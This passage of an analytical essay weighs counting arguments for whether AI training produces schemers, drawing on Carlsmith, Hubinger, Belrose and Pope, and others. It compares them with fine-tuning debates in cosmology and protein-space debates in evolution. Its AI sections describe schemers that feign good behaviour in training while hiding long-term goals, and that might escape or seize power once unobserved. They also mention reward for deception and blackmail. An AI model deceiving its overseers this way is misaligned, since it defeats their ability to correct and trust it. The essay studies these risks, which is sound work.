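This shows that training could overcome a ratio of 2^100, but not that it would. The steps help only if they eliminate schemers faster than non-schemers, and schemers that are good enough behave just like non-schemers in training. Carlsmith hopes that plotting for the long term takes effort an AI could otherwise put into its task, so that training may favour an AI that doesn't plot.

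Speed and simplicity could affect the result in two ways. A simpler goal might leave more of the network free for earning reward, which would improve its fit. Or training might favour simple goals even when they earn no extra reward, which would raise their prior weight. Hubinger has argued to Carlsmith that these are two views of the same thing, but Carlsmith isn't convinced. He compares the problem to predicting which house someone will buy when we know they are searching very hard for the cheapest one but understand their other criteria badly, and he would look at the prices first.

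The version that persuades him is what he calls the "hazy counting argument":

1. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to be a schemer and still get high reward.
2. So unless there is some further reason to think training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Here the number of goals is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't determine how likely scheming is. Carlsmith gives much less weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get a raise, since that depends on one peculiar goal. He calls the hazy version "unprincipled and informal" and admits that he may find it plausible partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

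### The same argument about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network *overfits* when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. A network that does well on new examples has to give specific answers to them, while one that overfits can give almost any answers. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by this argument training should produce networks that overfit.

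They apply this to a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers, counting numbers from 0 to 9,999:

- There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems.
- Each has one of 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998.
- There are therefore 19,999^100,000,000 ways to match problems with answers, or about 10^430,100,828.
- The training data contained 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves 19,999^99,999,008 possibilities, or about 10^430,096,561.

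If every remaining possibility were equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The chance that it would get more than half of them right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Calculated with logarithms, the chance is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

The parallel argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more of the bad solutions. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new examples, so an inability to represent bad solutions doesn't explain why networks generalise well.

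So we can't reliably predict what training produces from which kind of solution is most common among those that fit. Belrose and Pope think the mistake is using the principle of indifference at all, and that the hazy version of the counting argument uses it too. There also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit while getting high scores, and many machine learning researchers once expected overfitting for that reason. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

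### Goals as separate parts

Under Huemer's rule, someone could accept the lesson about overfitting and still count goals if an AI's goal explains the rest of its behaviour. Carlsmith reports that some people who discuss scheming picture an AI as having a "goal slot" and a separate engine that works out how to achieve the goal in it. Changing that goal would then leave the AI just as capable.

Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this way *goal realism*. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many habits for different circumstances, and people describe it as having a goal if that conveniently summarises its behaviour. They argue that a separate engine would be wasteful because, to serve any goal, it would have to keep information that is useless for the AI's actual tasks. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from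 separately trained, reusable parts.

Even an AI with an explicit internal target may not pursue it as a person would. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that has a language model generate many plans for an operation, scores each for its risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, because the scoring program happens to give that plan a mistakenly low score. They see no reason why the system would produce a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

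Belrose and Pope take an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. It might be aiming at flies, or at small black dots. In a pond where most black dots are flies, a frog would catch the same number of flies with either aim, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has one precise inner aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce AIs that do the same.

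This is a good answer to Fodor, but a weaker one to people who worry about schemers. If someone throws black pellets past the frog, it matters whether the frog snaps at them, whatever we say about its inner aims. Schemers are dangerous because they would act differently in situations that training didn't include, such as a chance to seize power. A goal reductionist can describe this as a pattern of behaviour and still ask how likely training is to produce it.

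Carlsmith also thinks that goals sometimes explain behaviour in an ordinary way. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and sees that the ticket will get him there. He argues that if advanced AIs plan as people do, they have goals in a strong enough sense for scheming to be possible. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if AIs have goals only in a looser sense.

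### How much the parallel proves

Carlsmith's main reply uses the example of Bob again, now in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. We then learn that on another day he could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he went golfing. We would have guessed the cinema based on the hazy argument, and we would have been wrong. Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake is much evidence about where Bob ate.

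Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen how networks behave. Someone reasoning from ignorance will sometimes give a high probability to something false, and should rely on better evidence once it is available. To use the success of neural networks as evidence against scheming, we need to know which property of the networks that generalise leads training to select them, and then show that schemers lack it.

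That second step is difficult. A network that had memorised 992 additions would fail on the next one, but a competent schemer would do well on ordinary new tasks, because failing would hinder its plans. Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously the kind of network that training avoids. If training avoids overfitting because it favours simple solutions, that bias might make schemers more likely.

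Belrose and Pope suggest some features of neural networks that could be evidence against schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith would rather see this sort of evidence developed than debate the principle of indifference. If the evidence is strong, it could outweigh the probability estimated by counting.

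He also asks what should replace that principle. Belrose and Pope say it works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair. Their explanation doesn't cover a case where one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there are no clues. Most people would give each resident a low probability of being the murderer, although nobody designed the town to make the residents equally likely to be one.

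### Functions, programs and parameters

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. For addition, they counted *functions*, which are complete lists of which answer goes with which problem. He agreed that nobody should do this, but said the arguments he likes count programs or settings of a network's *parameters* (its weights).

To show the difference, he asked readers to find the mistake in a short argument. The argument is that a learner given data points on a straight line should memorise them, because there is only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. The mistake is in counting only one way to learn the line. The line is a single function, but many programs produce it, including every program that adds useless code to a shorter one that produces it.

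Another commenter suggested thinking of a network as a one-megabyte computer file. If memorising the training data takes half of the file, 4 million bits are left, and they can be set in 2^4,000,000 ways. If a program for the general rule takes only one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are left, so 2^3,992,000 times as many files contain the rule as contain the memorised data. If we count files, then, we should expect the network to find the rule.

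Counting programs avoids the absurd conclusion about overfitting, but it makes the conclusion about schemers much harder to establish. The result depends on how many bits of a program each goal fixes, and nobody knows the real figures. Suppose having *some* long-term goal fixes 50 bits, and everything else a schemer needs is something any capable AI would have. If wanting what the developers want fixes 300 bits, schemers outnumber AIs that want this by 2^250 to 1. If it fixes only 20 bits, because the AI already has the right concept and only has to point to it, those AIs outnumber schemers by about a billion to 1.

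Critics also doubted that Hubinger's talk had been about parameters. He had said that there was only one Christ, but an enormous number of parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. In a typical network layer with 1,000 units, we can rearrange the units along with their connections without changing what the network does. That alone gives about 10^2,567 equivalent settings. Hubinger answered that he had been giving a simplified talk, and agreed that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to carry out the count.

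In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner agrees that counting functions was the mistake, and thinks a repaired argument must estimate what share of parameter space leads to scheming. Some experiments support using such shares to predict what training produces, but people would have to estimate them for AIs that don't exist yet. Turner rejects the argument until somebody produces a valid version, and adds that a failed argument need not have a better version.

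A co-author of the original essay went further and said that the correct calculation wouldn't be a counting argument. Networks start training with random parameters drawn from a distribution that their developers choose. A calculation that uses this distribution relies on a known fact about the training process, so it doesn't need to assume that all possibilities are equally likely.

### Weak evidence or none

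Turner says that the counting argument provides approximately no evidence of scheming. His claim is narrower than his essay's title suggests. He is discussing AIs that learn to predict text and then get some further training from human feedback. He leaves out AIs that developers deliberately train to act independently, and he does worry about people giving such systems large projects. He still wants developers to test their AIs for scheming.

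Barnett agreed that the strict version is very weak because a uniform weighting of goals is a bad model of training. He thought the hazy version was somewhat stronger but still weak. However, he called "no evidence" an overstatement and said it was far too early to put the probability of scheming at 0.1%.

Barnett finds it more plausible that scheming would arise because developers might accidentally reward deception more than honesty. In the simple model, this is a worry about fit, as in the row of the table where the intended goal fits badly, and it doesn't depend on how many goals there are. He still doubts that the result would be catastrophic, because he expects people to notice scheming in weaker AIs and spend more on preventing it if it proves serious.

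*Counting arguments in AI safety* also ends up between the two sides. A commenter compared a count to a growing, irregular mole, which is worrying but should still be examined by a doctor. Its author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but thought they should change our minds less the further they are from how developers train AIs.

This seems right about the hazy version. The example with 100 rivals shows that we can learn very little from the number of goals if we don't know their weights. But if many goals would survive training, good behaviour in training isn't enough to establish what an AI wants. Someone who was confident of the intended goal only because the AI had behaved well should become less confident.

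### What carries over from the older argument

Yudkowsky later claimed that goals have "unbounded degrees of freedom". Gyges argues that this claim also relies on reasoning from a random draw, because it is still about the size of a space. According to Gyges, developers instead start from human data and existing AIs and improve them in fairly small steps.

Like the older argument, the newer one needs a weighting and treats unwanted goals as the default unless someone gives a reason to expect otherwise. It also relies on the orthogonality thesis, since a schemer could hardly want almost anything if intelligence limited what it could want. But it doesn't assume a random draw from all minds. It assumes that developers search from what they already have, and it concerns what that search would miss. Gyges's objection is therefore much weaker against it, unless examining each new AI would reveal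 its goals as well as its behaviour.

The newer argument is also about whether an AI would scheme, which is a different question from whether its goals would be humanlike or acceptable. A schemer might have human goals, such as curing a disease by means its developers had forbidden, and an AI that doesn't scheme might still have goals nobody would accept. The newer argument needs assumptions that the older one didn't, including that the AI understands its training and cares about what happens afterwards.

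Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general version in the online supplement to their 2025 book. They ask why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained to steer towards, and answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." In a later review on the page of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Zack Davis objected that this would seem to rule out most of the successes of machine learning. He gave the example of an AI trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training games, it learned to go for the coin, even though countless other goals would also have fitted those games.

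Davis also asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident the chance of heads is close to 60%.

Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. The instruction "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next could fill in the rest. He agreed that neural networks don't start out able to deceive people, but said that anyone asking about a powerful AI already assumes training has given it such abilities. This removes one reason to think schemers are unlikely, though an AI can have the ability to deceive without using it.

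Byrnes thought the coin example was poor evidence about powerful AIs because the game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme. If it had the wrong goal, it would pursue that goal during training, where the developers could see and correct the mistake. He accepted that counting goals provides negligible evidence of disaster if there are other reasons to rule out AIs that understand their situation and scheme.

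## Whether improbability needs a well-defined probability: the fine-tuning debate in cosmology

Physicists and philosophers have a similar dispute about universes. Many think it is extremely improbable that a universe would be able to support life. Others reply that nobody has a way of weighting possible universes that would make this claim meaningful.

### The fine-tuning argument

The equations of physics contain numbers that physicists can measure but can't calculate from the equations. In *Cosmological fine-tuning*, Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025) count 31 of them, including some that describe the early universe. Small changes to several of these numbers would apparently have produced a universe with no stars, or even no atoms.

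One example is the Higgs vacuum expectation value, which sets the scale for the masses of particles such as electrons. If it were too large, protons and neutrons wouldn't stick together, and hydrogen would be the only element. If it were too small, hydrogen atoms would turn into neutrons, leaving no elements. Current theories make sense only up to about the Planck scale, where a single particle would be heavy enough to become its own black hole. Lewis and colleagues estimate that less than one part in 10^16 of the range up to that limit allows any significant complexity.

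According to the *fine-tuning argument*, such narrow ranges make a life-permitting universe improbable, so it needs an explanation. Some people attribute it to a designer. Others propose a multiverse, a huge collection of universes with different constants, in which only the habitable ones contain observers. Both explanations rest on the assumption that a narrow range means a low probability.

### Infinite ranges and coarse tuning

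Suppose a constant could have been any positive number, and intervals of equal width are equally probable. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, object that these probabilities can't add up to one. There are infinitely many such intervals, so the total is either zero or infinite, as it is for an endless list of equally probable minds.

If every finite interval gets probability zero, the width of the life-permitting range no longer matters. A range from 1 to 1.001 gets probability zero, and so does a range from 1 to a trillion. A "coarsely tuned" universe would seem just as miraculous as a finely tuned one. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) make the same point in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, using a range that extends ten billion units on either side of the constant's actual value. They add that updating on evidence can't raise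 a probability of zero, so no explanation could make a life-permitting universe more probable.

A defender could accept this and say that if a constant could have been any number at all, it would be surprising to find it below a trillion. But by the same reasoning, every finite value would be surprising, including those that would leave the universe lifeless.

The same problem arises for minds. If every program on an infinite list had equal weight, the probability that an AI's full specification will be shorter than a trillion trillion bits would be zero, because only finitely many programs are that short. We would then have to predict that the AI will be too large for any computer anyone could build.

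Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that a suitable probability measure solves the problem within ordinary probability theory. But such a measure can't give all intervals of equal length the same probability, so someone still has to justify favouring some values over others.

### Choosing a finite range

In *The Teleological Argument*, Collins (2009) replies that we should compare the life-permitting values of a constant only with the values for which we can tell whether life would be possible. The range of such values is finite, because physicists can't work out what would happen if a constant were far outside the limits of their theories. If the range has width *R* and the life-permitting part has width *W*, a uniform weighting gives life a probability of *W*/*R*.

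Colyvan and colleagues had already criticised this kind of restriction. If the range is too narrow, life becomes probable, and if it is too wide, the probability goes back towards zero. They joke that the choice of range itself needs to be fine-tuned. They make the same complaint about the philosopher John Leslie's analogy of a bullet that hits a fly surrounded by a large empty area. Leslie thinks the hit suggests a marksman, even if distant areas are so full of flies that any bullet there would hit one. Colyvan and colleagues object that someone has to decide how far the "local area" extends.

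For minds, a limit on size plays the role of Collins's range, and it is easier to justify because an AI has to fit on real hardware. The result might also depend less on where we put the limit. Doubling the range of a constant halves the share that permits life, because the life-permitting part stays the same width. But in the toy example with yes-or-no design choices, the number of human-like minds grew in proportion to the space, so their share didn't change. Nobody has shown that real minds follow this pattern.

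However, a limit on size doesn't restrict the range to cases we can evaluate, as Collins's rule does. The minds whose values we can assess with any confidence are mostly human, so human-like values aren't rare among them. We know nothing about nearly all the minds below a size limit of a trillion bits, so anyone who uses that limit to show that human-like values are rare has abandoned Collins's reason for having a range.

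Leslie's fly is a more useful analogy here, because the designs that developers could reach are in the local area around today's AIs. What matters is how common human-like values are among those designs, regardless of how common they are in the rest of mind space.

### Getting the weighting from a theory

Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, agrees that infinite ranges are a problem, but argues that the problem affects all of physics. A theory with an unknown constant doesn't predict anything without a prior for that constant. If no such prior were possible, physicists couldn't test the theory against any data, including data unrelated to life.

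He thinks physics avoids this in two ways. For constants measured in units of mass or energy, the theory breaks down above the Planck scale, which limits their range. Constants that are pure numbers might have an infinite range, but physicists consider values fairly close to 1 more likely than enormous or tiny ones, so they don't need a uniform prior.

For the Higgs value, Barnes calculates a probability of about 10^−33, which is far smaller than one part in 10^16. The two figures describe the same physical range. He treats the *square* of the Higgs value as uniform, and the other figure treats the value itself as uniform, so they differ in the same way as the answers for the areas and lengths of the iron cubes. His limits for life are that the square must lie between about 6 × 10^−35 and 10^−33 of its maximum. From these we can work out the probability on several scales:

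| Quantity treated as uniform | Probability of a life-permitting value |
|---|---|
| Square of the Higgs value | about 1 in 10^33 |
| Higgs value | about 1 in 4 × 10^16 |
| Logarithm of the Higgs value, over 40 factors of ten | about 1 in 65 |

The last row depends on an arbitrary lower limit, since a logarithmic scale never reaches zero. But it shows that a range can be tiny on one scale and not especially small on another.

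Barnes uses the square because quantum effects should add an amount of roughly Planck size to it. He also mentions Collins's point that a clever enough change of scale could make any successful prediction look trivial, even one accurate to one part in a billion. If physicists had to take every scale equally seriously, they could never count a precise prediction in a theory's favour.

This is a good defence of probabilities in physics, but it doesn't help the argument about minds, because no theory of mind space specifies a scale or limits. By Barnes's standard, "an AI's goals are like a pick from mind space" predicts nothing until someone adds a weighting. A theory of how training works could supply one, but it would cover only the results of training, not all possible minds.

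Koperski (2005), in *Should we care about fine-tuning?*, replies to the critics that cosmologists now provide the measures the argument needs. But Barnes, who defends fine-tuning, argues that a measure over a set of possibilities doesn't by itself determine how probable they are. For example, the philosopher Hans Halvorson had said that the chance of drawing yellow from an urn with 1 yellow ball and 99 purple ones is 1%, but Barnes points out that this depends on how someone picks the ball.

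Suppose there is a 50% chance that the picker ignores colour, a 25% chance that they want yellow and a 25% chance that they want purple. If the urn is transparent and the balls are easy to reach, the probability of yellow is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 25.5%.

If the urn is so deep and dark that the picker can't see or choose anything, the probability goes back to 1%. With a million balls instead of a hundred, the probability hardly changes for the transparent urn but drops to one in a million for the dark one.

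AI developers are like someone trying to draw a yellow ball from an urn. The disagreement about how well they can aim an AI's goals is like a disagreement about how well that person can see into the urn.

### Probabilities without dice

Other critics of fine-tuning think probability doesn't apply to the constants at all. The physicist James Wells, quoted in Fowlie's *It's all in your head* (2026), says that if nothing like a throw of dice chose the constants, they are "just so" and nobody can call them improbable. Fowlie replies that probabilities can describe our uncertainty about something that is already fixed. A program that prints the 10,000th binary digit of pi will print the same digit every time, but someone who doesn't know the digit still needs a way to express their uncertainty.

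This also weakens one objection to the argument about AI, Goertzel's complaint that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. A defender can agree and reply that the uncertainty is only in our knowledge of the outcome. But then the probability has to take account of everything we know, including what the developers want and what data they use, whereas someone wondering about a distant digit of pi usually has no comparable information.

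Fowlie also gives an example, from particle physics and unrelated to life, of a conclusion that holds under most changes to the prior. The Z boson has a mass of about 100 in the usual units. In one simplified theory, its mass equals an unknown constant. In another, the square of its mass equals 10^36 minus the square of an unknown constant. The square of the mass is about 10^4, so the second theory requires the two numbers being subtracted to agree to about 32 digits.

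If both theories use the same prior for the constant, with every tenfold range equally likely, the observed mass favours the first theory by a factor of about 10^32. Someone could avoid this result by giving the first theory a much wider prior, but if the second theory's prior covered 10 factors of ten, the first theory's would have to cover about 10^33 factors of ten. Someone could also avoid it by giving the second theory a prior with an extraordinarily narrow peak at the value it needs.

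The commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post similarly argued that a weighting of possible minds gives human values much weight only if information about those values is built into it. In the Z boson example, a narrow peak would be suspicious because nothing in the theory explains why the constant should have that value. A peak near human values wouldn't be suspicious in the same way, because developers' efforts or human writing could cause it.

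### Ignorance and improbability

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, raises a deeper objection to representing ignorance as a probability. He imagines two multiverses in which Planck's constant, a basic constant of quantum physics, varies between universes. In the first, we have no information about its values. In the second, we know that a random process spreads them over a wide range, which gives us good evidence that the constant in any given universe lies outside some small interval. In the first, we have no evidence either way, but representing our ignorance by a spread-out prior would make us just as confident as in the second.

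He calls one result of this confusion the "inductive disjunctive fallacy". People start with no evidence for or against each of many possibilities, and conclude that they have strong evidence that one of them is true. The argument about AI can make the same mistake. Having no evidence about whether an AI will want any particular one of a billion inhuman goals doesn't give us strong evidence that it will want one of them.

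Norton proposes that when the evidence is completely neutral, every claim it leaves open should get the same degree of support, and that this degree isn't a probability. One of his arguments changes the scale, as White's argument about the cubes did. If we are neutral between equal ranges of a constant and also between equal ranges of its square root, then a value of the constant between 1 and 2 must have exactly as much support as a value between 1 and 4. White rejected this kind of result as absurd, but Norton accepts it and gives up probability instead.

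Norton's proposal is hard to accept when applied to AI. It would give "the AI will want to count the sand on Boracay" as much support as "the AI will want something else". Most people would find the second claim far more credible, even if they couldn't say by how much. But Norton intends his rule only for complete neutrality, and we do know something about how people build AIs. His more general demand is more reasonable. He wants some fact about the world to justify a probability before we use it, and the number of conceivable minds isn't a fact of that kind.

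Norton also shows how a guess can come to look like knowledge. Suppose we know nothing about which of infinitely many values a constant has, and happen to give the 135th value a probability of 0.095% and the 136th a probability of 0.005%. If evidence then rules out all the other values, we become 95% sure that it is the 135th, although none of the evidence favoured it over the 136th. The same can happen with AI goals that produce the same behaviour in training. If someone's prior for scheming was a guess, their confidence after learning that an AI behaved well may mostly reflect that guess.

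### Explaining a fact and making a forecast

The main difference between the two debates is that we already know the universe permits life. The fine-tuning argument uses a low probability to compare explanations of that fact, while the argument about AI uses one to predict something nobody has observed yet.

Barnes illustrates such comparisons with two theories. One allows a constant to have any value from 0 to 1, and the other says it is exactly 0.5. An experiment then finds that it is 0.50002, give or take 0.00005. The first theory gave only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a value in that range, while the second predicted one with certainty, so the result favours the second theory by 10,000 to 1. Barnes emphasises that without a second theory to compare it with, the low probability wouldn't be a sufficient reason to reject the first.

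Comparing explanations often requires only a very rough weighting. If a rival explanation made life likely, observing life would strongly favor it over chance, whether the probability of life by chance was 1 in 10^16 or 1 in 10^33. A forecast is made without such an observation, so it depends directly on how plausible each explanation was to begin with.

Suppose Alice is 99% sure that AI goals are like random draws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being acceptable. She puts the other 1% on developers being able to aim for acceptable goals and succeeding half the time. She should then forecast about a 0.5% chance that the first advanced AI will have acceptable goals, and nearly all of that 0.5% comes from the possibility that developers can aim.

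If the first AI does turn out to have acceptable goals, the odds that developers can aim rise to about 5,000 to 1, and Alice should give the next AI about a 50% chance of having acceptable goals too. The rarity of acceptable goals, which had made her pessimistic, is now her reason to think the goals weren't drawn at random. Colyvan and colleagues make a similar point about the universe. If we don't know how the possible values of a constant are distributed, a life-permitting value is at least as good evidence that the distribution is concentrated on such values as it is for a designer.

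Alice has to know that the AI's goals really are acceptable before she changes her mind. Nobody doubts that the universe contains life, but a schemer could be mistaken for a success. If a schemer were certain to look acceptable and most random goals produced schemers, seeing an AI behave well would only slightly raise the odds that developers can aim.

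## Whether rarity matters when a process searches: the debate over evolution

Nobody has watched a process move from one possible universe to another, so cosmologists have little to go on except the range of possibilities. Biologists, however, know that evolution moves through a vast space of possible proteins. Proteins, which carry out most of the tasks in living cells, are chains of amino acids. Living things commonly use 20 kinds, so there are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, and most of them probably do nothing useful. Some critics of evolution have concluded that it could never have found the useful ones.

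### The argument from improbability

The astronomer Fred Hoyle gave the best-known version. He compared the chance that higher forms of life arose at random with the chance that a whirlwind in a junkyard would assemble a Boeing 747. Creationists took up the comparison, although Hoyle was an atheist who thought life came to Earth from space.

Carrier (2000), in *Bad Science, Worse Philosophy*, explains how Hoyle arrived at a chance of 1 in 10^40,000. Hoyle put the chance of getting one working enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, at 1 in 10^20. He counted about 2,000 enzymes in all of biology and multiplied their chances together. Carrier objects that this is the chance of getting all 2,000 in a single random trial.

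The multiplication also treats the enzymes as unrelated, but new genes usually start as copies of old ones. Gyges's example is the proteins that detect red and green light in the eye, which are about 96% similar. In humans each has 364 amino acids, and about 10^474 chains of that length are possible, but only about 15 changes separate one protein from the other.

The plant physiologist Frank Salisbury made a more careful case in *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene* (1969). He accepted the fossil record and natural selection, but doubted that random mutation could supply new genes for selection to act on. His later essay *Doubts About the Modern Synthetic Theory of Evolution* (1971) goes through the calculation:

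- A gene with 1,000 DNA letters, each of four kinds, can take about 10^600 forms.
- Suppose oceans 2 kilometres deep cover 10^20 planets and are full of DNA that copies itself a million times a second, with one change each time. In four billion years they produce about 10^85 different genes.
- If 10^100 of the possible genes would do the job, one in 10^500 is suitable.
- The chance that any of the 10^85 is suitable is then about 1 in 10^415.

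Salisbury knew that the result depends on how much of a gene has to be exactly right. He discussed an estimate that the working part of an enzyme needs only two particular amino acids, or seven at most. With two, one sequence in 400 would be suitable, and with seven, about one in a billion. Salisbury thought 15 or 16 more likely, which would mean roughly one in 10^20. A search in his imaginary oceans would easily find any of these. As with the yes-or-no design choices for minds, rarity depends on how many positions must be right, regardless of the chain's length.

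### Maynard Smith's word game

The biologist John Maynard Smith answered Salisbury by questioning whether overall rarity matters at all. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), he compared evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every step has to be a word. He had already used the same example in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962):

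WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

There are 456,976 strings of four letters, so someone typing them at random would need about that many tries, on average, to get GENE. A player who starts from WORD and changes one letter at a time needs four steps.

Every step has to be a word because selection usually eliminates a useless protein before a second mutation can repair it. Suppose any particular mutation happens in one bacterium in a billion. In a population of ten billion, about ten bacteria will have it. But if an improvement needs two particular mutations at once, only one such population in a hundred million will contain a bacterium with both.

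Maynard Smith worked out when a network of working proteins can exist. Let *N* be the number of proteins that are one mutation away from a working protein, and *f* the fraction of them that are at least as good in some environment. The condition is

*fN* > 1.

The same reasoning applies to a chain letter, which keeps spreading if each recipient passes it on to more than one new person on average. A four-letter word has 100 neighbours, because each of its four letters could be any of 25 others, so more than one neighbour in 100 has to be a word. GORE has more than ten neighbours that are words. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, but the genetic code lets a single mutation reach only about 1,000 of them, so *f* has to be above about one in 1,000.

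That condition applies to the neighbours of working proteins, so the share of all sequences that work can be far smaller, as long as the working ones are close together.

The condition doesn't guarantee a path to every useful protein. Eight-letter words mostly form small, isolated groups, and even among four-letter words Maynard Smith mentioned ALSO and ALTO as an isolated pair. He left open what fraction of useful proteins evolution can't reach. He also set aside the origin of life, because the first proteins had no earlier working proteins to evolve from, so the share of random sequences that work at all does matter at that stage.

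Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2024), in *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap*, searched for paths between pairs of real proteins. Their program added, removed or replaced one amino acid at a time, and used a neural network trained on protein sequences to estimate whether each intermediate would work. One pair, both β-lactamases (enzymes that protect bacteria from antibiotics such as penicillin), shared only 36% of their sequence and differed at 163 positions. The program built ten paths between them, and the intermediates scored about as well as the two real enzymes. When the researchers made the changes in a random order instead, the intermediates scored worse than either enzyme. Between two proteins with different folded shapes and only 12% of their sequence in common, even the best path went through a short stretch of sequences that probably wouldn't work.

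These are predictions, and Kantroo and colleagues think their paths probably aren't viable at every step. Their program also had a set destination, which evolution doesn't. They cite a laboratory study of two β-lactamases that differ at only five positions. The five changes can be made in 120 orders, and only a small fraction of these increased resistance to the antibiotic at every step, so a usable path can exist among many unusable ones.

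### Why feedback matters more than size

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a monkey trying to type "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", a line from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Dawkins estimated that a computer trying strings at random would take about a million million million million million years to hit on the line.

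He then wrote a program that started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, and used the copy most like the target sentence to produce the next generation. In three runs, it reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Dawkins calls this *cumulative selection* because each round starts from the best result of the last one, whereas in single-step selection every try starts afresh.

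A simpler program makes the effect of size easier to calculate. It changes one random character at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the match worse. It needs about 3,000 tries on average to reach a sentence of 28 characters. Doubling the length to 56 characters raises the number of possible strings from about 10^40 to about 10^80, but it raises the average number of tries only to about 7,000.

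What makes a much bigger difference is how often the program gets feedback:

| When the program learns that it is right | Typical number of tries |
|---|---|
| After each correct letter | about 3,000 |
| After each complete word | about 280 billion |
| Only after the whole sentence | about 10^40 |

In the second row, the program uses nearly all its tries on METHINKS because it has to get all eight letters right at once. The difficulty of a search therefore depends mainly on the largest jump it has to make without guidance. A huge space with feedback at every step can be far easier to search than a much smaller one without feedback.

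Dawkins warned that his program is misleading in one important way. It compares every string with a distant target, but evolution has no long-term goal and favours only what helps an organism survive and reproduce now.

### How rare working proteins are

Biologists have tried to measure the rarity that Salisbury could only guess at. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and kept those that stuck to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one random sequence in 10^11 can do this.

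In 2004 Douglas Axe estimated a much smaller share for another enzyme, a β-lactamase. Nobody could make enough random sequences to find a working one by chance, so he started with a version that barely worked and randomly replaced ten amino acids at a time, keeping the enzyme's pattern of water-repelling parts. He extrapolated that one sequence in 10^64 with this pattern would work. After allowing for sequences without a suitable pattern, and for other structures that might do the same job, he put the overall share as low as one in 10^77. Experiments on a different enzyme, chorismate mutase, suggest a share of about one in 10^23.

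These figures differ so much partly because the tasks differ. Sticking to a molecule is easier than speeding up a chemical reaction, and Keefe and Szostak accepted any structure that worked. Some of the proteins they counted were also unstable. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes an ATP-binding protein evolved in the laboratory that stayed folded and in solution only when ATP was plentiful. The researchers later selected variants that could bind ATP even in the presence of chemicals that unfold proteins. Counting only stable proteins from the start would have given a smaller share.

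Extrapolating from single positions to a whole protein adds further uncertainty. If a protein has 150 positions and each independently tolerates 37% of the alternatives, about one sequence in 10^64 would work. If each position tolerated 50%, it would be about one in 10^45. A moderate error about single positions therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 10^19.

*Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), from The Panda's Thumb, reports that Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, cited Axe's work at a key point in an article. But a contributor to *Miller: Axe Decisively Confirmed?*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, points out that Axe studied one activity in one kind of structure, so his result doesn't measure the share of sequences that do anything useful. The argument about AI has the same ambiguity if it counts minds with human-like values but draws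 a conclusion about minds whose goals humans could accept.

At the other extreme, *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* (2008) calls numbers like 20^100 "straw men" and argues that there are many routes to useful proteins. Many routes can exist even if only a small share of sequences work, although the argument is hard to reconcile with Axe's experiments if he is right about how small that share is, even among sequences with a suitable pattern. β-lactamases are the rarest proteins in these estimates, yet Kantroo and colleagues could connect them most easily.

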